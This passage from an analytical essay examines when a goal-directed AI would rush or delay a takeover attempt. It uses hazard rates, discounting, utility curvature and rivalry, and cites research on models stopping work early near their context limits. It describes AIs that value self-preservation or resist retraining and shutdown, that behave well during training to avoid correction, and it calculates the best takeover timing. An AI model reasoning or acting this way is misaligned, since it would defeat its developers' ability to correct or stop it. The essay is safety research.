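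The premise helps explain an AI's haste because it greatly increases how much is lost by waiting. An agent that wants resources and an agent that wants to save living people may both have no time preference, yet in a month's delay the second loses a share of what it values nearly 40 million times as large. Even a small concern for living people would be enough to matter. If an AI stood to gain mostly galaxies, but living people accounted for 0.2% of the value it had at stake, it would still lose more than a millionth of the total by waiting a month.

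Such haste disappears if the agent can stop the losses another way. In Bostrom's formula, the loss from waiting comes from the difference between m₀ and m₁. If ordinary medicine brought the death rate down to the level expected after a launch, waiting would lose no years of life, and the only reason to launch early would be the hope of a better life. The treatment would not have to exist yet. Bostrom gives the example of people who become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could wait fifty years for a safer launch and lose no more lives than in ten years at present rates. An AI that wanted to save living people could likewise wait if it could first persuade humans to use a treatment it had developed.

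### An AI that wants to preserve itself or its values

The same reasoning applies if the AI values its own present instance, meaning the particular running copy of the model. Suppose it wants only for that copy to keep running, there is a 1% chance each month that someone will end the copy for good, and a successful takeover would make the copy safe. Delaying the takeover by a month then reduces its expected value to the AI by about 1%. An AI that wanted galaxies could also want to avoid shutdown, but only because shutdown would stop it from getting them, whereas this AI values the copy's survival for its own sake.

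Whether an AI counts as preserved depends on its exact goal. If it regards any copy of its trained parameters as itself, a developer could remove its reason for haste by storing the parameters securely. If it cares only about the process now running, neither a stored copy nor a promise to restart the model later would satisfy it.

An AI might also want there to be powerful agents that share its present values. Further training could erode those values without ending the AI's existence. If each month of training destroyed 1% of what the AI wanted to preserve, it would again lose 1% by waiting a month, and it would lose nothing by waiting if the developer stopped training it. An AI that only wanted a record of its values to survive would have no reason to hurry, because a text file could hold that record.

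These rates are hypothetical, and it is not clear that any current system has goals like these. There is better evidence on the more modest question of whether AI systems rush their work when they believe they are about to run out of time or space.

### Language models that expect to run out of room

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A long programming task can fill the window, so the end of the window can act as a deadline.

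Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that Anthropic's model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even when it had plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to prevent this, so Cognition had to repeat them at the end.

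Cognition had more success when it switched on a version of the model with a window of a million tokens but stopped every session at 200,000. The model appeared to have much more space, though what it could use was still limited as before, and it went back to working normally. This comes close to changing only the model's belief about how much space it had. However, Cognition reported no figures, and switching to the larger window may have changed other things about how the model ran.

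Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name doesn't imply that the model has feelings. Anthropic describes it as wrapping up work too early as a model approaches what it believes is its context limit. In Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5, summarising the earlier conversation to free up space was not enough to prevent this, so engineers had to start a fresh agent with an empty context window and a set of notes. The problem was gone in Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5, so it is not a fixed property of language models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the fresh starts "dead weight" with the newer model.

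In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the behaviour by giving six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so its length is known in advance. Other language models then searched each model's reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long to write out. Such statements appeared in 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. On puzzles of equal difficulty, a model was about 15 percentage points less accurate when its reasoning included such a statement.

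In those cases the models also overestimated the tokens in their answers by about 24%, but otherwise underestimated them by 19%. Igbinedion and colleagues infer that the models gave up because they overestimated how much room the task needed. The evidence is fairly weak. The researchers asked for the estimates after the models had answered, and they did not vary what a model believed about its limit. The automatic readers agreed only moderately with human ones. In some cases the task really would have exceeded the limit. The paper gives about 25 tokens per move for the Claude models, so the 4,095 moves for twelve disks would take over 100,000 tokens, well above the 64,000 those models could write.

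The team also trained a smaller model on successful solutions that contained no such statements. On seven-disk puzzles, which it had not been trained on, the share of attempts with these statements fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy only rose from 3% to 7%. This suggests that lack of ability caused most of those failures. Agents also don't generally overestimate what a task will take. *BAGEN* (2026) tested agents' estimates of how much more of their budget they would need, and found that the estimates were more often too low than too high.

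*OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, provides the most direct test of how belief about a time limit affects behavior. It kept the task and tools the same and changed only the time limit given to Claude Opus 5.5. When told it had four hours, Opus stopped sooner, often after about an hour on aircraft design. No run reached its limit, so the limit could only have affected the work through what Opus was told.

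A due date only partly explains the result. An agent that wanted the best possible design and had four hours to finish it would have no reason to stop after one. The design could probably still have been improved. In a separate test on *OWE-Bench*, two models scored 7 to 8 points higher on aircraft design with one full-length run than with the better of two half-length runs. Opus seems to have read the limit early, planned a smaller amount of work, and kept to that plan even though it had time left.

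Shorter experiments support the same conclusion. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025), models used an average of 5.5% fewer tokens on difficult science questions and 10.6% fewer on easier ones when urgent wording was added. But models don't always respond to a real deadline. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models negotiating with each other readily reached agreement when the limit was a number of turns, but often failed when the researchers stated a time limit in seconds only once, at the beginning. Agreement became more likely when the researchers repeated at every turn that the matter was urgent, without giving any number. The models could evidently hurry, but they either did not track the time or did not act on it.

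Adjusting to a known budget may be sensible. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tests the hypothesis that coding agents solve at least as many problems, with less waste, when they know their token limit. Every agent in the experiment has the same enforced limit, but only some are told about it, while others get a neutral sentence of the same length. This separates the effect of knowing the limit from the effect of reading an extra instruction.

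Early stopping can have causes other than a belief about time. *Polished but Unresolved* (2026) identifies a pattern in models' internal activity, near final submission, that makes them more likely to hand in work that looks complete but does not meet every requirement. Altering that activity changed the behaviour. The researchers mention planning mistakes and missing evidence as other possible causes. A developer writing for O'Reilly describes a model that kept pressing him to release his software even though he had told it there was no deadline. One anecdote proves little, but a model could have learned to hurry from its training data, where most software projects have deadlines. In that case, telling it that it has plenty of time would not be enough to slow it down.

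## The risk of losing the chance

An agent with no deadline and no preference for sooner over later still has a reason to hurry if its opportunity may not last. Developers might shut an AI down, retrain it to pursue different goals or replace it with a newer model, and a war or natural catastrophe could end its project. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something ends the agent or its opportunity. Economists and biologists have long used hazard rates to explain discounting. Only one of the sources below, a forum post, applies the idea to an AI deciding when to act, and the rest of that application is a reconstruction.

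### A known hazard

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describe a blackbird waiting beside a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows, which will eat unripe fruit, may arrive first and eat everything. Even if the blackbird doesn't mind when it eats, it should value the berries less the longer they take to ripen, discounting them at the crows' hazard rate (the chance per unit of time that they arrive, given that they haven't yet).

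To see why, let S(t) be the probability that the opportunity still exists after t years, and let h be a constant hazard rate. In a short time dt, the opportunity disappears in a fraction h dt of the cases in which it has lasted so far, so

dS/dt = −h × S, which gives S(t) = e^(−ht)

If losing the opportunity leaves the agent with nothing, a good worth V that is t years away has an expected value of e^(−ht) × V. An exponential discounter with a rate of h would value the good the same way. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, notes that the result applies to a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average outcome. An agent that is not risk-neutral about how long it lasts could discount differently.

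An agent that is sure to succeed whenever it acts therefore loses as much by waiting as an exponential discounter would, with the hazard rate h in place of the discount rate r. At a hazard of 10% a year, the agent would accept a risk of about 1 in 120 to avoid a month's delay. To stay below Greenblatt's threshold, it would have to believe that its chance of losing the opportunity was less than 1 in 83,000 each year. An AI controlled by people who could switch it off would have to trust them a great deal to believe that.

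The same equivalence holds in reinforcement learning. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that two agents agree on the value of every course of action if one uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step in a safe environment and the other doesn't discount but has a 1% chance of dying at each step. They would therefore make the same choices, and an observer would have to change the risk to tell them apart.

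### An unknown hazard

An AI may not know how much danger it is in. Suppose it thinks its hazard is equally likely to be 50% or 1% a year, which gives an expected hazard of about 25%. At the higher hazard, it would have only an 8% chance of lasting five years, so surviving that long makes the higher figure much less plausible. Its expected hazard falls to about 5% after five years and 1.4% after ten, even though the actual hazard hasn't changed.

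A gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, makes this easy to calculate. If the agent's initial belief about the hazard h is proportional to

h^(a−1) × e^(−bh)

then its expected hazard is a/b. The probability of surviving t years at a hazard of h is e^(−ht). By Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies its initial belief by this probability, which replaces b with b + t and leaves everything else the same. Its expected hazard after surviving for t years is therefore

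a / (b + t)

and, as seen from the start, its probability of surviving that long is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/b)^a

With a = 1, this is a hyperbola. If b is also one year, it is 1/(1 + t), the function that describes a hyperbolic discounter. The agent behaves roughly as if it had already watched for b years and seen a losses. With a = 1 and b = 10, it expects a 10% hazard at the start, 5% after ten years and 1% after ninety.

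Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, simulated agents with beliefs of this kind. In one task, an agent could spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it for later returns. It spent at first, then switched to investing once it had survived long enough to think the risk was low. In another, an agent on a line first moved towards a small reward nearby, stayed there for a while, and later set off for a larger one further away. Agents with a constant known hazard never switched in this way. The researchers could also estimate a and b from the times at which an agent switched, but tried this only on simulated data.

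An agent's behaviour also depends on how its uncertainty about the risk is distributed. Fedus and colleagues tested this in an environment called Pathworld, where an agent chooses one of several paths and collects a reward if it reaches the end alive. The first path has one step and a reward of 1, the second has four steps and a reward of 2, the third has nine steps and a reward of 3, and so on. Each episode has its own hidden risk of dying at each step, which averages 5% across episodes. An agent that discounted hyperbolically estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best agent that used a single exponential rate.

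The single-rate agents went wrong mainly because a long path is worth more than you would expect from the average hazard. At a constant hazard of 5% per step, an agent would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 100 steps. If the hazard varies between episodes, as it does in Pathworld, the chance is about 17%, because some episodes are nearly safe. However, one of the exponential agents picked the best path even though it valued the other paths badly. And when the hidden hazard came from a different distribution than the hyperbolic agent assumed, the hyperbolic agent had only a slightly lower error than the best exponential agent (0.235 against 0.266).

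The same team built a hyperbolic agent for Atari video games, and it beat a strong standard agent on 14 of 19 games. A version that learned values for many discount rates at once but acted on a single exponential rate did about as well, so the improvement didn't depend on hyperbolic choices. The experiments show that an agent can be trained to act as if it faced an unknown hazard, and that this helps where such a hazard exists, but not that agents develop these beliefs on their own.

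An agent that learns about its hazard also differs from the inconsistent hyperbolic discounter, even when both start with the same weights. After the learning agent survives m years, its weight on a good t years further away is S(m + t)/S(m). Dividing by S(m) scales all its original weights by the same constant, so the new weights meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. If a and b are both 1, the agent's weights match those of Miller and Yampolskiy's self-modifying AI up to a constant, but it gets them by updating its beliefs instead of rewriting its preferences.

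Dasgupta and Maskin use this difference to criticise the theory as an account of human behaviour. People who plan in January to save for Christmas often spend the money in the summer, as if they had become less patient. Someone who discounted only because of an unknown hazard would do the opposite, since every month in which nothing went wrong would make waiting seem safer. Dasgupta and Maskin instead explain the behaviour by people's uncertainty about when a reward will come. A larger, later reward may be attractive partly because it might arrive early, and it loses that advantage as time passes and it doesn't arrive. An AI might similarly wait at first for a good opportunity that could turn up at any time, and later settle for a worse one.

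Having survived so far is a reason to expect further survival only if the hazard is roughly constant. If an AI knows that its developer retires every model after two years, having lasted twenty-three months is no reassurance, because the AI faces something closer to a deadline.

### When to make a single attempt

So far the agent has gained nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that it can make one irreversible attempt at its goal, and that its chance of success improves with preparation. After t years, the chance is

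P(t) = 1 − 0.6 × e^(−t/2)

which starts at 40% and approaches certainty. If both a failed attempt and a lost opportunity leave the agent with nothing, it should choose t to maximise e^(−ht) × P(t), its probability of still having the chance multiplied by its probability of using it successfully. Setting the derivative to zero gives

P′(t) / P(t) = h

The agent should wait for as long as its chance of success is growing, in proportional terms, faster than its opportunity is disappearing. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder with an equivalent rule for launching superintelligence, in which the best moment comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. For the P(t) above, the solution is

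t = 2 × ln[(0.3 + 0.6h) / h]

| Hazard per year | Best time to act | Chance that the attempt succeeds | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 billion (patient baseline) | 42 years | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.0012% (Greenblatt's threshold) | 20 years | almost 100% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 6.8 years | 98% | 92% |
| 10% | 2.6 years | 83% | 64% |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 50% | 42% |
| 75% or more | at once | 40% | 40% |

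In the first row, the loss of reachable galaxies is treated as the only hazard. Even so, the agent would stop preparing after about 42 years, because by then its chance of success could hardly improve. At the other extreme, the agent acts immediately at any hazard of 75% or more, since its chance of success never grows faster than that. An agent facing a 50% hazard gains very little by waiting for the best moment. It succeeds 42% of the time if it waits four months and 40% of the time if it acts immediately.

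The agent would also revise its date if it learned something new. At a hazard of 10%, it plans to act after about two years and seven months. If it discovers after one year that the hazard has risen above 29%, it should act at once, because its chance of success is then growing by 29% a year. Not knowing the hazard makes the agent wait longer. If it starts with an expected hazard of 50% (with a = 1 and b = 2 years), it should wait about eight months, instead of the four it would wait if it knew the hazard was 50%, because it will become more confident of its safety as it survives.

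### Hazards that end with success

A successful attempt would remove only some hazards. If an AI escaped its developer's control for good, the developer could no longer shut it down, but an unstoppable physical catastrophe would remain just as likely.

An agent that knows the hazard has the same reason to hurry before it succeeds, whether success would remove the hazard or leave it in place. If success would produce a steady flow of value for as long as the agent lasted, then at a hazard of 1% a year, a month's delay would lose the agent the same amount of value in both cases. If success removes the hazard, the agent then becomes as patient as the baseline and can spend centuries planning its first expedition to another galaxy. But if the hazard remains, the agent keeps discounting at 1% a year and has little reason to send the expedition at all, since it expects to last only about a hundred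 years.

An AI that expected to be safe once it had succeeded could therefore want galaxies billions of light years away and still accept a considerable risk to save a month. A removable hazard could explain this combination, which a constant rate of time preference can't. We could infer almost nothing about how the AI would behave after success from its effective discount rate beforehand.

If the agent doesn't know the hazard, the two kinds differ even before it acts. Take the agent with weights of 1/(1 + t), whose expected hazard starts at 100% a year. If success would remove the danger, a month's delay reduces the value it can expect by 7.7%. If the danger would continue throughout a project lasting 10 billion years, the same delay reduces it by only 0.35%, as it did for the hyperbolic discounter. The second loss is smaller because most of the value lies in the cases where the hazard is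 very low, and the agent loses little of that value by waiting a month. When the hazard is high, the agent wouldn't have lasted long even after succeeding, so it has little to lose.

Hazards and impatience can have opposite effects on when to act. In Bostrom's model, impatience usually delays the launch, but the best pause becomes somewhat shorter if people's yearly risk of death doubles once the finished AI system exists. In the simpler model above, the agent has no existing life to protect while it waits, so impatience would add to the hazard rate and make it act sooner.

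### Would an AI be in this position?

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to an AI that has learned an arbitrary goal, understands that it is being trained, and behaves well to avoid correction. In the usual account, such an AI waits to seize power until it is almost certain to succeed, but the post argues that it may not have that long. Further training might change its goal, developers might deliberately correct it, or they might abandon the model because a competitor's is better or the company's leadership has changed. An AI that recognised these risks might try to seize power while its chances were still poor. The first attempt could then come from a system that is less capable than people expect, and easier to stop.

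The urgency depends largely on whether training threatens the AI's goal. If the AI performs well on every task just to get through training, its goal no longer affects its performance, so training might put no pressure on the goal to change. The author is sceptical, because training would put no pressure on the goal to stay the same either, and could alter it as a side effect. An AI might learn to protect its goal by manipulating its own training, but that would remove the urgency only if it learned to do so before it could attempt a takeover.

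The AI might accept small changes to its goals. The author suggests that it would compare the rate of "goal decay" with the rate at which its chances were improving, which is the stopping rule above with goal decay as the hazard. This comparison is harder if goals drift gradually, because halfway through a large change the AI would judge the rest of the change by its new goal and might no longer want to resist it. It would therefore have to decide early, while it still cared about its original goal.

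The post also considers risks that the AI couldn't avoid by protecting its goal, such as the company failing or a disaster affecting all of civilisation. The author guesses that these are smaller than the risk from training, but thinks they might set a minimum level of urgency. The post doesn't estimate any of the risks, so it gives a possible reason for haste without showing how strong that reason is.

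One commenter replied that besides waiting or seizing power, an AI could trade with people, seek legal rights, or argue publicly for its values, and that its writings might keep influencing people after its deletion. The author agreed that the argument had left this out, and that takeover is much less attractive when it is unlikely to succeed. In the model above, these alternatives make the AI wait longer. Suppose an AI that lost its opportunity would still get half of what it wanted by such means, but would get nothing after a failed attempt. At a hazard of 10% a year, it would wait about four years instead of 2.6. At 50%, it would wait about 21 months instead of four months, and it would rather never try than try immediately.

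Another commenter doubted that AIs would have fixed goals, and so doubted that they would rebel to protect them. The same commenter did expect premature attempts, mainly through overconfidence, if one grants the assumptions of people who are very worried about AI. Others discussed whether an early AI would reason this carefully about timing. One expected some systems to act too soon and others to wait too long. Someone else replied that any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably be quite rational overall. The commenter who had predicted mistakes in both directions accepted this for an AI's understanding of the world, but not necessarily for its reasoning about its own values and future selves. That doubt seems reasonable, because training gives a system plenty of practice at predicting the world and perhaps much less at deciding how far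 to trust its successors. But it concerns only whether an AI would choose the best time to act, and the pressure to act early remains.

### Which risks count

Not every danger to an agent belongs in its discount rate. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work this out for people, who face two kinds of risk. In each period, everyone dies at once with probability M, and if that doesn't happen, each person dies separately with probability m. The model contains no pure time preference. Someone who cares only about their own life weights the next period by

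(1 − M) × (1 − m)

and makes no distinction between the two risks. Someone who cares about a whole family line weights it by

(1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b)

where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors cancel and only the risk of extinction remains. Children insure the family against individual deaths, but nothing insures it against everyone dying together. The insurance is only partial from the point of view of a gene, because each child carries only about half of a parent's genome, so some of m stays in the discount rate.

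For an AI, the equivalent of an individual death might be the deletion of one running copy. If the AI only wants some agent to achieve its goal, and many other copies share that goal, losing one copy hardly matters. The main risk is an event that affects every copy at once, such as a change to their shared parameters or a decision to retire the model. A successor with partly different goals is like a child that inherits only some of its parent's genes. If an AI expects its developer to replace it about once a year, and expects each successor to achieve 90% of what its predecessor wanted, it should discount at about 10% a year. An AI with no like-minded successors and a 10% yearly chance of deletion should discount at the same rate.

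Growiec and Prettner also claim that when people come to believe extinction is more likely, they discount the future more, which makes them less willing to invest in preventing it. They allow an exception for measures that people believe will work, but this covers most of the cases that matter, since few people would pay for prevention they thought was useless.

The paradox holds for some effective measures but not others, depending on how much of the risk they remove. Halving a yearly extinction risk of 1% raises humanity's expected future from 100 years to 200, while halving a risk of 2% raises it only from 50 to 100, so the more dangerous world gains less, as the paradox suggests. But a measure that cut either risk to 0.01% would add slightly more years in the more dangerous world (9,950 against 9,900). Similarly, an AI in great danger has little reason to make itself a bit safer if it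 will soon face another threat, but it has a strong reason to seek an outcome that would end the danger.

### A belief about the future

An agent can hurry because it believes it might lose a reward by waiting, even if it has no preference for having things sooner. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) likewise treat doubts about whether a promised payoff will arrive as separate from pure time preference and additional to it. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* makes the same point about Sozou's theory, which assumes that people value a delayed reward at its expected value, and so doesn't include a dislike of waiting. Under that theory, people discount steeply only because they see a high risk of not getting the reward.

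Growiec and Prettner stress that discounting depends on the risks an agent believes it faces, not the actual ones. An AI in no danger of being shut down would hurry if it wrongly expected to be, and an AI whose developer planned to retire it would not hurry if it didn't know. Actual death rates also explain little of how people discount. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis that puts the average discount rate in experiments at about 33% a year, while fewer than 1% of people die each year. If perceived risk explains the rest, it must be a risk other than death, such as the experimenter not paying.

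Belief in a hazard doesn't produce haste by itself, however. The agent must also prefer the outcome in which it keeps its opportunity. Let V be the value of success to the agent, L the value of what happens if it loses its opportunity, and F the value of what happens if its attempt fails. For an agent that is sure to succeed if nothing stops it first, a short delay of d years is worth a risk of about

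p = h × d × (V − L) / (V − F)

If an AI faces a 10% chance of being replaced each year, and replacement would be as bad for its goal as a failed attempt, it would accept a risk of failure of up to 1 in 120 to avoid a month's delay. If a like-minded successor would achieve 90% of the goal after a peaceful replacement, but a failed attempt would lose all of it, the acceptable risk falls to 1 in 1,200. If the successor would also take over after a failed attempt, the acceptable risk goes back up to 1 in 120, because replacement and failure would each lose only 10% of the goal. If the successor would do exactly as well as the AI, the AI has no reason to hurry, unless part of its goal is to be the one that succeeds.

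## Growth, diminishing returns and rivalry

A marginal discount rate measures how much more an extra unit of resources is worth now than later. Growth or diminishing returns can make this rate high even for a patient agent. For example, an AI whose factories double in number every few months would be foolish to lend them out at a low interest rate, because one factory now could be several by next year. It might seem to strongly prefer the present, yet lose almost nothing if its whole project started a month late. But a rival could make the delay harmful too. Christiano and Greenblatt both mention competition between AIs, but most of the other applications to AI here are reconstructions.

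### The Ramsey rule

For an agent that spends its resources as it goes, economists usually calculate the marginal discount rate with a formula that *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change?* credits to Frank Ramsey (1928):

r = ρ + σg

Here ρ is pure time preference, g is the rate at which the agent's spending grows, and σ is how fast the value of an extra unit of spending falls as spending rises. If σ is 0, that value stays constant, and if σ is 1, it halves each time spending doubles.

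The formula follows in one step. An agent that spends c gains c^(−σ) in utility from an extra unit. If its spending grows in proportion to e^(gt), an extra unit after t years is worth, compared with an extra unit today,

e^(−ρt) × e^(−σgt) = e^(−(ρ + σg)t)

The value of an extra unit of consumption falls at a rate of ρ + σg, where ρ is the rate at which the agent discounts future well-being, σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption rises, and g is the growth rate of consumption. If the agent cares equally about its well-being at every date, ρ is zero, but the value still falls at a rate of σg when consumption is growing.

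In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use the rule to argue that interest rates would rise if investors expected advanced AI soon. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. The rate is higher because people who expect to be much richer next year have less reason to save, even though their impatience, ρ, is unchanged.

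Their ρ also includes the probability of death, so a threat of extinction would raise the rate too. An observer therefore couldn't tell from a high interest rate alone whether investors expected to become richer or to die. As evidence for the effect of growth, Chow and colleagues plotted the rates on inflation-linked bonds in four countries against later growth, and found that higher rates tended to come before faster growth. They ran no formal tests, and many of their data points cover overlapping periods, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

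### A loan and a late start

Now take an AI with no time preference whose utility is proportional to the resources it eventually controls. Both ρ and σ are zero, so the Ramsey rule gives a rate of zero for anything the AI spends on its final goal. But during its early growth the AI spends nothing on that goal, because it reinvests everything. If its resources grow at a continuous rate of 100% a year, one unit becomes

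e^(1/12) ≈ 1.087

units in a month. Anyone who wanted to borrow a unit for a month would have to return about 8.7% more, or the AI would do better to keep it. An AI with σ equal to 1 would ask for the same interest if it spent a fixed share of its growing resources as it went along.

Suppose the first AI instead lent out everything it had for a month and got back exactly what it had lent. Its whole project would then resume where it had stopped, one month late, so the AI would lose only the patient baseline, about 1 part in 60 billion.

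The two figures are compatible because growth at this rate can't last. Resources growing at a continuous 100% a year increase about 22,000-fold in ten years, so the AI would soon be using everything nearby. After that, it could expand only as fast as its ships could travel, and starting a month earlier would gain it only a month of travel.

If this AI permanently lost half its resources during the boom, it would fall only about eight months behind, because its resources double in that time. That delay would reduce what it could eventually obtain by about 1 part in 7 billion. The AI could therefore demand 8.7% interest on a one-month loan and still be nearly indifferent to a loss that would ruin a human investor.

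This changes if the AI's horizon arrives while its resources are still growing. An AI that wanted to own as much as possible on a particular date would lose

1 − e^(−1/12) ≈ 8%

by starting a month late. The loss is the same whether the date is one year away or ten, provided that growth continues until then. For this AI, the interest it asks for is a good guide to how much it minds delay.

The marginal discount rate can also understate how much an agent loses by waiting. Suppose an agent wants a constant flow of some good until a fixed horizon and can't invest. Its marginal discount rate is zero until then, but if it has a year left and starts a month late, it still loses a twelfth of the total it could have had.

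### Utility that levels off

The patient baseline assumes that the AI values the last galaxy as much as the first. An AI might instead value each additional galaxy less, or have a bounded utility function, which never exceeds some maximum however many resources it gets. Levelling off in this way makes the AI less hurried, even though it has little interest in the vast resources it could gain by being patient.

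Let u(R) be the AI's utility from eventually controlling resources R, and let a delay put a small fraction f of them out of reach. The AI loses about f × R × u′(R), where u′(R) is the value of one more unit when it already has R. If failure leaves it with nothing, its delay cost is

p ≈ f × R × u′(R) / [u(R) − u(0)]

When utility levels off, the last unit is worth less than the average unit, which is worth [u(R) − u(0)] / R. The fraction multiplying f is therefore less than 1, and p is below the patient baseline. The table shows how far below for an AI that could reach 20 billion galaxies.

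| Utility from R galaxies | Cost of one month's delay |
|---|---|
| R² | 1 in 30 billion |
| R | 1 in 60 billion |
| √R | 1 in 120 billion |
| ln(1 + R) | 1 in 1.4 trillion |
| 1 − e^(−R) | practically nothing |

The AI in the last row gets 99% of its maximum utility from fewer than five galaxies, so losing access to a few more each year doesn't matter to it. In the first row, each extra galaxy is worth more than the one before, but this only doubles the loss from delay. Utility would have to rise with about the 60,000th power of R for that loss to reach Greenblatt's threshold of one part in a million.

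If the AI kept some resources after a failed attempt, p would be higher, but not by much. If it kept half of what it could have won, p would be at most twice the baseline for any of the utility functions that level off. p could exceed the baseline by a large factor only if the AI would keep nearly everything after failing.

Greater curvature, meaning a higher σ, can raise the marginal discount rate and also lower the loss from delay. In the Ramsey rule, a higher σ makes an agent with growing resources value present spending more, relative to later spending. In the formula for p, it makes the agent care less about the last galaxies, which are all it loses by waiting.

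Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to have a bounded utility function of this kind. Its main example is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of any payments it expects. An AI with this function would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of controlling the universe. Forethought proposes it as a way to make rebellion unattractive, since people could easily afford to pay such an AI to cooperate.

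Forethought separately supposes that the AI might discount future payments at 10% a year, so that $394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day. Even this discount rate would give the AI almost no reason to hurry a takeover. If success were worth a trillion dollars in a century, its present value would be about $73 million, still far more than the AI needs to reach almost its maximum utility, so another month's delay would make no noticeable difference.

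This works because the AI discounts the dollars before it converts them into utility. If it discounted the utility itself at 10% a year, a month's delay would reduce that utility by about 0.8%, no matter how quickly its utility levelled off. A bounded utility function also wouldn't make the AI patient if it might lose its opportunity altogether, because it would then lose the first few galaxies as well as the rest.

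### Risk aversion about how long one lasts

An agent can also be risk-averse about how long it will last. Suppose one agent will certainly last ten years, while another has an even chance of lasting one year or nineteen. Their average lifespan is the same, but many people would prefer the certain ten years. The usual calculation of hazard discounting does not account for this preference.

In *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* (2006), Bommier showed that risk aversion about length of life can itself produce time discounting. In *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (2007), he developed this idea into a rival to the standard economic model. The agents in his model have no pure time preference. They add up their well-being over their whole lives, weighting every year equally, and are risk-averse about the total. This gives them a reason to enjoy things early, because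 the worst outcome is a short life in which they also saved most of the pleasure for later.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose an AI values its own running time after a successful takeover, and each year of it is equally good. If it runs for D years afterward, its utility is 1 − e^(−aD), where a higher a means more risk aversion. The AI faces a constant hazard h before and after the takeover.

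Now offer it a small extra benefit t years after its success. It will receive the benefit only if it lasts that long. If it goes on to last D years in all, the benefit adds utility in proportion to a × e^(−aD), which is the value of a little more good time on top of D years. The probability density of lasting exactly D years is h × e^(−hD). Adding up all the cases in which D is greater than t gives

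∫ h e^(−hD) × a e^(−aD) dD = [ah / (a + h)] × e^(−(h + a)t)

The value of the benefit therefore falls at rate h + a, so the AI's marginal discount rate exceeds the hazard, h, by its risk aversion, a.

A late start has a different effect. If the takeover happens d years later, the AI has a probability of e^(−hd) of surviving until then. If it survives, it faces exactly the same prospects as it would have faced by starting immediately, because the hazard is constant. Its expected utility from success, a / (a + h), is simply multiplied by e^(−hd). If the time before success is worth nothing to it, and failure ends its existence, the delay cost is

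p = 1 − e^(−hd)

and a has disappeared. The AI's attitude to risk makes no difference because waiting and gambling threaten it with the same outcome, which is to have no good time at all.

With a hazard of 1% a year and *a* = 10%, the AI would discount small benefits at 11% a year. An observer who treated this as its time preference would expect it to accept a risk of about 1 in 110 to save a month, but it would accept only 1 in 1,200. It would accept even less risk if it enjoyed its existence while it waited. If a year of waiting were half as good as a year after success, it would accept only about 1 in 2,400.

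Lowering the hazard might not make the AI much more patient about small benefits, either. The AI would be less likely to be cut off in any given year, but it would have more future to lose if it were. In this example, these two effects on the risk-averse part of its discounting cancel exactly. If the hazard fell from 1% to 0.1%, the AI would still discount small benefits at 10.1% a year, while its loss from delay would fall by 90%.

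Bommier found a similar tension in human mortality data. He imagined 30-year-old Americans in 1937 who discounted the future at 4% a year, and calculated how the fall in death rates by 1960 would have changed their discount rate. It fell by about a quarter of a percentage point in the standard model, but by 1.7 points with the kind of risk aversion in the example above. After 1960 the discount rate rose slightly, even though people were living longer, because death rates fell mostly at older ages and 30-year-olds had more years to lose.

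These calculations show what the model implies, but not that people fit it. In *Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk*, a survey of Americans found that roughly 75% of respondents were not neutral about risks to their length of life. That is a problem for the standard model, but some of those respondents may like the risk rather than dislike it. Bommier also cites studies in which groups with higher death rates discount the future more steeply, and the difference in discount rates is much larger than the difference in death rates. His model can explain this, but so could other differences between the groups, such as how urgently they need money.

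He also proved that under any single pattern of mortality, agents with his kind of risk aversion can save and spend almost exactly like agents with a positive time preference. An AI might therefore seem impatient in when it chooses to use its resources, even if it only dislikes uncertainty about how long it will last.

### Races between AIs

So far the AI has had no competitors. Suppose now that two equally large AIs both double their resources every six months, and that they will eventually divide everything within reach in proportion to their size. If one of them pauses for a month while the other keeps growing, its resources are 2^(−1/6), or about 89%, of what they would have been. Its share falls to

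0.89 / (0.89 + 1) ≈ 47%

If one AI pauses for a month while its rival continues, it loses nearly 6% of what it would otherwise have obtained, even though the total hardly changes. If both pause for a month, each keeps half, and they lose only the few galaxies that move out of reach in that time.

The loss depends on how large the AI is compared with its rivals:

| Share before the pause | Share after pausing alone for a month | Fraction lost |
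|---|---|---|
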